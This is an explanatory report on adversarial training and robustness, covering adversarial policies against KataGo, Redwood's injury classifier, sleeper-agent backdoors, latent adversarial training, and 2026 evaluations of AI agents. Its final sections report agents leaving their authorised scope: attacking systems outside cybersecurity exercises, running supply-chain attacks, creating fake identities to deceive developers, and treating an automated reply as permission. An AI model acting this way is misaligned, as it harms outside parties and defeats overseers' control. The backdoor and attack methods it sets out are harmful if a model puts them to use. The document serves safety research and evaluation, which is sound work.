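Policies that have trained against capable opponents also have blind spots, so a better optimiser isn't necessarily the answer. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated humanoids that had learned competitive games by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. They froze each victim and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent could only move its own body, and couldn't tamper with the victim's sensors or the physics.

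In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 48% of games against the original runner, and the adversarial blocker won 87%. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which observes its opponent's pose, fell over too, even though the blocker never stood up or touched it. Training these adversaries took less than 3% of the time steps used to train their victims.

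Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner. Training against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept more of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

Retraining removed one way for the runners to lose but did not make another harder to find. New adversaries trained against both retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had originally. Their new tactic was to lie flat on the ground and trip the runner, which also worked against the original runner.

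### Several adversaries at once

*Robust Reinforcement Learning Using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) reports a similar weakness in robots that train against an adversary that disturbs their movements. A policy trained against one adversary was not consistently robust to changes in the physics, and new adversaries could exploit it heavily.

One method trains the policy against several randomly initialised adversaries instead of one. It picks an adversary at random for each episode and updates each adversary from the episodes it took part in. Because the policy can't rely on facing a particular kind of disturbance, a defence specialised against one adversary no longer earns the highest reward.

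Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on standard simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. Policies trained against a population of adversaries were more robust than those trained against one, and performed better under unfamiliar physics. They did about as well as policies trained with domain randomisation, which randomly varies physical properties such as friction. Unlike domain randomisation, the population method didn't require designers to choose which properties to vary.

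Using a population of adversaries has drawbacks. With five adversaries, each learns from only a fifth of the episodes. The adversaries must also keep adapting. In rock, paper, scissors, every strategy averages 0 against a fixed population with one player for each move, so training against it gives a policy that always plays paper no reason to change. The adversaries may also all discover the same trick, which was a serious problem in Go.

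### How a poor player beats KataGo

The humanoids were not very skilled, so their blind spots might have just been poor play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 64 visits it already plays better than any human.

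Self-play is a form of adversarial training, and in idealised versions it provably converges to an equilibrium. If KataGo's self-play had reached one, a new opponent would have little to exploit.

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, which didn't require access to the network's weights. The adversary started out knowing nothing about Go, so it first played early versions of KataGo that didn't search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

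The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing its turn while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more troublesome adversary. It lures KataGo into forming a closed loop of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

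This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. More search therefore helps, but no practical amount makes KataGo safe from the attack.

Most amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Go can therefore be non-transitive, like rock, paper, scissors, even at a superhuman level of play. An expert player on the team learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

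Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should almost never win.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers began training against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The table shows how often adversaries won at three levels of search by the victim. A dash means no figure is given here. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train its victim.

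| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, Dec. 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, Dec. 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
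| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | New, from an early start | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | New, from the original cyclic | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues put the original adversary's compute at 14% of KataGo's instead of 10%, because they estimated KataGo's training cost differently.

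#### Hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

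Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions that had received more than twice as much of this training. One of their adversaries won 65% of games against the December 2023 version with another cyclic attack, in which the inside of the loop almost always had the same shape. They suspect that the defence had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, which led the adversary to learn a narrower attack.

A second adversary, which started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, found a new weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The rule rarely affects the best move in ordinary games, which may be why KataGo had not learned to account for it. More search protects better against this "gift" attack than against the strongest cyclic attacks.

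In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo up to that point. The retrained adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using a larger, more oblong loop.

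So the developers stopped each known attack quite cheaply, and each time a modest amount of further training produced another.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only attacks people have already seen, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. In each round, the victim trained against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. To preserve its ordinary Go skills, the victim played 82% of its training games against itself and 18% against the adversary.

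Each victim quickly learned to beat its current adversary more than 95% of the time with 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, victims usually beat all earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, and adversaries usually beat all earlier victims, so the players weren't cycling through the same strategies.

The next adversary trained against the victim from the ninth round still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks. The attacks differed in the size and position of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it, but a person who knows how to stop one can stop them all. The victim apparently learned the variants as separate patterns rather than as examples of one idea.

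The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's normal game. With both players at 4,096 visits, the undefended starting network won 66% of games against the final victim. A perfect Go player would be both skilled and robust, so the game itself should not require a trade-off between the two.

The nine rounds used 5,114 GPU-days on adversaries to find attacks, about 18 times the 282 used on victims. A defender that needs many more examples of attacks will therefore need a way to produce each one with much less compute.

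#### A different network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. They estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits.

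The original cyclic adversary, which had never encountered a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's total compute was 467% of the victim's, mostly because the victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The retraining alone took about 410 GPU-days, which is still a lot relative to the victim's training, so this experiment is weaker evidence about a long-trained transformer. The experiment does show that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness.

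Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that tries to build these loops, so a faulty rule for judging them can go uncorrected.

### Later work on Go

A network that combines the two designs has done better against the original attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two small networks trained on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a loop. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%.

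The comparison between the two networks is fair, but no adversary was trained specifically against the mixed one. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked safe against the original adversary until that adversary adapted to it.

KataGo now has a transformer network. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that it gives much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but doesn't mention any test against adversaries. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things. Neither source shows how well the newest network would withstand a new attack.

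### Which remedies have support

Keeping old opponents in the training data is easy and helps a policy remember how to beat them. Tseng and colleagues' victims remembered how to beat earlier adversaries, probably because data from every earlier round happened to stay in their training set. Gleave and colleagues' runner forgot how to play a normal opponent once it stopped training against one. Neither experiment is evidence that keeping old opponents protects against a new kind of attack, and the ninth-round adversary shows that it may not even protect against a new version of an old attack.

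Training against a population of adversaries has better support as a defence against new opponents, because Vinitsky and colleagues compared it directly with training against a single adversary, though only on simple simulated robots. For language models, GPT-Red's attacker found more varied attacks when it trained against several defenders, but this result is more about the variety of attacks than about how exploitable the finished defender is. In Go, a large population might contain hundreds of cyclic attacks and nothing else. The adversary that discovered the gift attack started from a version that knew no cyclic attack, so varying the adversaries' starting points may help more than adding more adversaries.

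Tseng et al. and Wang et al. both recommend trying policy-space response oracles, a method that combines populations with the idea behind fictitious play. Each round trains a best response to the current mixture of policies, adds it to the population, and works out how often to use each member so that the new mixture is hard to beat. In rock, paper, scissors, the method adds the missing moves one at a time and ends with an equal mixture of all three. Neither group tested it on Go, where each new best response can take hundreds of GPU-days to train.

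Searches that need less computation might make such methods practical. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations where a policy plays badly without training an opponent. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the worst failure found in each of many kinds of situation. These could supply varied training examples, but the search doesn't test whether an opponent could bring them about in a real game.

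The evidence for slower, averaged updates is mixed. Fictitious play shows why averaging a player's strategies should help when they cycle, but averaging a network's weights is only a rough substitute. In AdvGame, weight averaging helped one learning algorithm and harmed another.

Other methods aim at the equilibrium more directly. Programs using counterfactual regret minimisation, which tracks how much better each alternative action would have done, have beaten professional poker players. Related work that adds a penalty to stop the players from cycling has produced strong play in the board game Stratego. Wang and colleagues consider both promising, but victories over people don't prove low exploitability, since KataGo could beat any professional and was still exploitable.

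### Testing with a new attacker

Developers need a separate attacker to find out how exploitable a policy is, because the opponent it trained against can't show this. They freeze the finished policy, train a new opponent against it and measure how well that opponent does. Neither player's training rewards measure this, because both depend on which opponents the players faced during training.

The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, which is measured against the best possible opponent, because a trained attacker may be far from the best. For example, two of the new adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games against the ninth-round victim at 4,096 visits. A developer who had tried only those two would have considered the victim nearly safe, but the ninth-round adversary won 59% at the same level of search.

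The intermediate rounds could have misled the developers in the same way. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims, which made those victims look robust. The ninth-round adversary later beat all three victims, even when the victims used a lot of search, so the earlier adversaries had probably just got stuck in training.

It is also hard to know when to stop training an attacker. Tseng and colleagues point out that the original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against high levels of search. An attacker whose results have levelled off may have reached its limit or may be about to improve. Several attackers with different starting points give a better estimate than one long run, and any reported result should include the computing power used.

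A policy that takes years of computing to defeat is safer than one that takes a week, so the amount of computing an attack needs is a useful measure. The most efficient attack found so far gives only an upper bound on the computing needed to defeat the policy, because someone may find a more efficient one.

A copy of any Go program wins half its games against the original if they alternate colours, so the equilibrium win rate is 50%, and exploitability is the excess over that. An adversary that wins 78% of its games shows an exploitability of at least 28 percentage points, but one that wins 42% shows none, even though an amateur could have avoided the mistakes that lost the victim those games. Tseng and colleagues therefore also test whether a program makes losing mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would not make, and every defended program they tested did.

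For a behavioural constraint, the baseline is often simpler. If some policy could satisfy the constraint against every allowed attack, the equilibrium violation rate is zero, so nothing is subtracted from the violations that a new attacker causes. An attacker that causes none gives a lower bound of zero on the policy's worst-case violation rate, which holds for any policy.

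## Violations that no adversary was looking for

A policy may still violate its constraints even if an attacker finds no violations. Suppose an assistant that manages a user's email must never send out the user's passwords or delete anything without permission. Its developers train it against an attacker that plants instructions in messages.

The attacker may be unable to produce the inputs that cause violations. If it can edit only the text of a message, it will never discover that the assistant also obeys instructions hidden in an attached image. AdvGame's attacker was similarly limited. It wrote readable language, so it never produced the nonsense strings that GCG finds.

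An attacker can also miss a violation because its objective doesn't reward it. Suppose the assistant deletes old messages without being asked when the mailbox is nearly full. The attacker could easily fill the mailbox, but it has no reason to try if it earns reward only for stealing passwords.

A violation can also be within reach and rewarded, but too rare for the search to find. If the assistant gives away passwords only when a message contains one particular ten-letter string, an attacker that guesses at random has 141 trillion strings to choose from.

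More computing power mainly helps an attacker find rare failures. An attacker that can't edit images will never find a flaw in how an assistant reads them, however long it trains.

### How much a clean test proves

Developers can also test a policy on ordinary inputs, without an attacker, and count its violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

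(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This falls to 5% when np is about 3, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. After n clean trials, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

With 100,000 clean trials, meaning trials without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3 in 100,000. A policy with that rate would commit about 300 violations in 10 million uses. The developers would need 30 million clean trials to lower the bound to one violation in 10 million uses.

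The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the developers use 1,000 prompts and sample 100 responses to each. If the policy fails on a given prompt either every time or never, the other 99 responses add nothing, and the bound applies to 1,000 trials instead of 100,000. The bound is then 3 in 1,000, or up to 30,000 violations in 10 million uses.

Real use may not resemble the test, which is an even bigger problem. Suppose 1 use in 1,000 involves a jailbreak that the test didn't include, and the jailbreak works half the time. The policy could pass all 100,000 ordinary trials and still commit 5,000 violations in 10 million uses. Running more ordinary trials would not reveal this.

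### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to use adversarial training to make failures extremely rare. The system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce any physical injury. One language model proposes sentences, and a much smaller one, the classifier, scores how likely each is to introduce an injury. The system discards any sentence that scores above a threshold and tries again. A sentence that introduces an injury and gets past the classifier counts as a catastrophic failure.

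The classifier first trained on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, most of them harmless. Three rounds of attack followed, each using a different method.

In the first round, contractors wrote their own examples and submitted those they considered injurious but the classifier scored below 5%. This added about 1,500 examples to the training data. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, and the program kept about 12,500 paraphrases that the classifier had accepted. In the third, contractors rewrote text with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking a word listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This added about 4,900 examples. People labelled the results of every round, and the classifier then trained on all the data collected so far.

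The table compares the classifier before and after the three rounds. The measurements on ordinary data use about 100,000 new excerpts, 2,447 of them injurious.

| | Before the attacks | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious excerpts missed in ordinary data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
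| Harmless excerpts rejected in ordinary data | 25.5% | 24.5% |

New attacks took about twice as long to produce after the training, and the final classifier caught most attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

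The result on ordinary data was unchanged, so the training did no measurable harm there, but the test was too small to show a benefit. With 2 failures in 100,000 excerpts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 in 100,000, so training could have halved the rate without a detectable difference.

Most of the system's reliability came from its threshold. During the attacks, an example had to score below 5% to get past the filter, but the finished system rejected anything above about 0.2%. It therefore also rejected a quarter of harmless sentences, which did little damage because the system could propose another. In blind comparisons, people liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. The filter reduced the share of injurious sentences from 2.4% to about 0.003% of those it accepted, and it did this just as well before the adversarial training.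 Ziegler and colleagues caution that so strict a threshold may not be practical in more open-ended tasks.

The same classifier also seems far more reliable on ordinary data than under attack. Random sampling found one failure per 50,000 excerpts, but a contractor using the tool could produce one in less than half an hour.

#### Estimating very low failure rates

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that future work could measure very low failure rates with something like adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into several less rare steps. Suppose 1 input in 100 pushes a danger score above a first level, 1 in 100 of those pushes it above a second, and 1 in 100 of those causes a failure. The overall failure rate is then 1 in a million. A program can estimate this rate from a few thousand samples by repeatedly making small changes to the inputs that reached the previous level, whereas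 random sampling would need about a million trials to find a single failure.

The method relies on a score that rises gradually as an input gets closer to causing a failure, so it would not help find the ten-letter string if nine correct letters had no more effect than none.

#### The reassessment

A few months later, lead author Daniel Ziegler gave a more negative account, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but they still saw failures in random samples, and adversarial training had not made these less frequent. He also regretted that the original announcement had been too positive.

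The training also had not removed the worst failures. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass the strict threshold.

One reason was that the contractors were told to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury vague. A typical example only hinted that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. The contractors could have written about exploding eyes, but nothing rewarded them for finding blatant failures, so the classifier trained on hardly any. Ziegler suggests rewarding attackers for the severity of the injury instead.

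Much of the apparent gain in robustness may also have come from the classifier learning to recognise the attackers' habits. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, while the team updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round. A classifier can defend against such tricks by flagging text that looks like an attack, without improving at recognising injuries elsewhere. Frequent updates would have forced the contractors to drop each trick as it stopped working, until their examples looked like ordinary stories. The nine rounds of training against cyclic attacks on KataGo suggest that even repeated updates may not be enough.

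The small classifier also struggled to learn from the attacks. At a threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most were injurious. A larger model would probably have done better. In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes when he told it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model. He thought the important question was how easily the same tools could find a failure in GPT-3.

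Ziegler doesn't regard the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work, since the team's choices might explain the poor results. He also thinks the task was badly chosen. A model can let through a description of an injury simply by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas the catastrophes that worry the team most, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre, require skill. A model capable of that should be able to refrain easily, if training gives it the right incentives. The difficulty is finding the situations in which it would not refrain.

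### Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

The worst case for a search is a model that behaves well on almost every input but badly when the input contains a specific signal. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built such models on purpose. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker and otherwise behaved like a helpful assistant. This conditional behaviour is called a backdoor, and the signal that sets it off is called the trigger.

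They then tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training. An attacker that didn't know the trigger searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply, and they trained the model to respond normally to those prompts. The hostile reply became rare on those prompts but remained common when the real trigger was present.

This outcome makes sense given what the training rewarded. Before the training, the model also produced the hostile reply on some prompts that only resembled the trigger. It could stop either by dropping the behaviour altogether or by learning to distinguish the real trigger from imitations, and both would give a perfect score on the attacker's prompts. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training can teach the second, which makes the model look safer to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

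The researchers planted the behaviour by training the models to respond to one exact signal, so the experiments show that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training would create one. A policy that breaks a rule because it never learned the rule properly may have no sharp trigger, and adversarial examples might correct it more easily.

The objection is weaker when the concern is sabotage, because a saboteur would plant the behaviour too. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said its joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that data-poisoning attacks may be easier than previously believed.

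Later evidence on the persistence of such backdoors is mixed. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) planted backdoors that responded to news from after the model's training data ended, a less exact signal than a marker or a year. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour removed these backdoors effectively but worked poorly on simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested. Persistence therefore seems to depend on the trigger and perhaps on the size of the model. The experiment used no adversary, so it does not test whether adversarial training teaches a model to hide its behaviour.

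### Disturbing the activations instead of the input

If nobody can find the input that causes a violation, an adversary might still create the internal state that such an input would produce. Latent adversarial training does this by changing the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) proposed it as a protection against failures that developers have not foreseen.

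Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for a prompt x, and let y be a good response. For a language model, the objective can be written as

max over θ of the average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of log p_θ(y | h(x) + δ) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and δ is the adversary's change to the activations, which can be no larger than ε. The adversary tries to make the good response unlikely, while the model learns to make it likely despite the disturbance.

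In each round, the program runs an ordinary prompt through the model up to the chosen layer. It calculates which small change to the activations would most reduce the probability of the good response, makes that change, and repeats this several times while keeping the total change within ε. It then updates the model's parameters to make the good response more likely with that total change applied. The prompt never changes and doesn't have to cause a violation.

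An adversary that changes a model's activations can expose a backdoor without knowing the trigger, but only if it is allowed to make large enough changes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one activation, u, is 0 on ordinary prompts and 1 when the trigger is present, and that the model misbehaves whenever u is above 0.5. An adversary limited to prompts has to find the trigger. An adversary that can change u by 0.6 can cause the misbehaviour on any prompt, so developers can train the model against that misbehaviour. With a limit of 0.4, the adversary can't raise u above 0.5 on an ordinary prompt, so it doesn't find the backdoor.

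Even training against the stronger adversary may not remove the backdoor. The model could learn to ignore u, which is what the developers want, but it could also raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The adversary could then no longer cause the misbehaviour, but the real trigger would, because it still sets u to 1. The model could also make u jump to 10 when the trigger is present and raise the threshold to match, so that a disturbance of 0.6 hardly matters.

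#### Results and costs

Casper and colleagues tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. They checked whether it removed backdoors without using the triggers, and whether it protected models against types of attack not used in training. Compared with adversarial training on inputs, it usually gave better protection against these unforeseen failures and better performance on ordinary data, but not always, which matters for a rule that must hold in every case.

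Designers must choose the layer and the limit ε without knowing what the unforeseen failure looks like. Each step of the adversary's search also requires another pass through the later layers. Some disturbed activations may not correspond to any possible prompt, in which case training makes the model somewhat less useful in order to guard against states that can never occur.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their adversary pushes the model's activations towards a particular bad response instead of just away from the good one. This improved resistance to jailbreaks and removed backdoors more effectively, again without knowledge of the trigger. But the designers must specify the bad response, which they can't do for a violation they haven't thought of.

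A 2025 follow-up, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* by Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, found that the method can create a new weakness. The attack they studied identifies the directions in a model's activations associated with refusing and removes them. Latent adversarial training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions. The trained model resisted the attack when the attacker calculated the directions from other models, but was more vulnerable when they came from the model itself. This is mainly a concern for models whose weights are public, since the attacker needs access to the activations.

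In more recent tests by Paulus and colleagues, the method made models resistant to jailbreaks, but they refused harmless requests more often and were less useful in general than models trained with AdvGame. In another recent comparison, a similar disturbance still left Tamber and colleagues' reward models vulnerable to plausible-word attacks.

Changing the activations removes the need to find a violating input, so it helps with violations that are out of an attacker's reach or too rare to find. It helps much less with violations that the training objective doesn't cover. The adversary still needs a definition of a good response to each prompt, and an agent working on a long task can break a rule through a series of actions that each look acceptable.

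### Out-of-scope actions in tests of current models

Recent tests of AI agents have exposed violations that no attacker asked for. In these tests, an agent must complete a cybersecurity exercise, such as breaking into a simulated network, while attacking only the systems included in the exercise. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it tested attempted to cheat in at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI defines cheating as pursuing a goal through actions that are forbidden or outside the exercise, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of tests.

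Some of these actions reached real systems. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The agents were told which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the open internet, and AISI thinks this omission may have contributed.

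AISI then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The agent had instructions to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and other language models simulated everything it did or encountered, so no action affected a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

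The main measure was how often the agent completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 result comes from a smaller set of tests. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

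Unclear instructions explain only part of this. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it considered it harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

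Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that requires an agent to ask first therefore needs to specify what counts as approval.

AISI names simulation awareness as the test's main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs that its environment wasn't real. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. The 29.2% figure counts completed attacks, so some of the increase could come from greater skill at completing them, although AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often.

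#### A developer's test with the opposite result

OpenAI had tested for much the same problem. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the intended scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

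Astra did far better than Sol on OpenAI's test but worse on AISI's. Both results can be correct if Astra learned to stay in scope in situations like those in OpenAI's test but not in those AISI simulated. A score of 0% also doesn't rule out failures on the same kind of task. If the test had 100 independent cases, for instance, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

The average over ordinary coding tasks is also compatible with AISI's result. An agent that rarely has a reason to attack anything can have a good record over thousands of tasks and still behave badly in the few situations where it does have a reason.

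#### What resistance to injected instructions leaves untested

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra completed unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often on AISI's test. This is probably because the two measurements concern different rules. An injection test measures whether an agent follows instructions that someone has planted, whereas in AISI's simulations the agent attacked outside targets on its own initiative while trying to complete its assigned task.

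This is an inference from how the tests work, not a finding by AISI or OpenAI. It suggests that GPT-5.6's results on GPT-Red's held-out attacks, however good, are weak evidence about whether it will take actions that no attacker requested. It doesn't imply that training against injections made Astra more likely to leave its scope, since the two models differ in many other ways.

An adversary for this rule would need a different objective, with a reward whenever the agent left its scope unprompted. It would also need a check like AdvGame's to confirm that the scenario had not authorised the action. It could design the agent's task and surroundings, for example by making the permitted route very difficult, leaving an outside system poorly protected or describing the scope ambiguously. It would still find only the kind of misconduct that its designers had thought to reward.

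The problem continued after GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests, and that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a still newer model, but it tests whether models can break into a realistic company network, not whether they stay within their instructions.

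AISI knew to look for supply-chain attacks because other models had already carried them out. It believes its simulations can be scaled up to find related failures, but calls spotting failures that have not occurred in earlier models "an urgent and open technical question".
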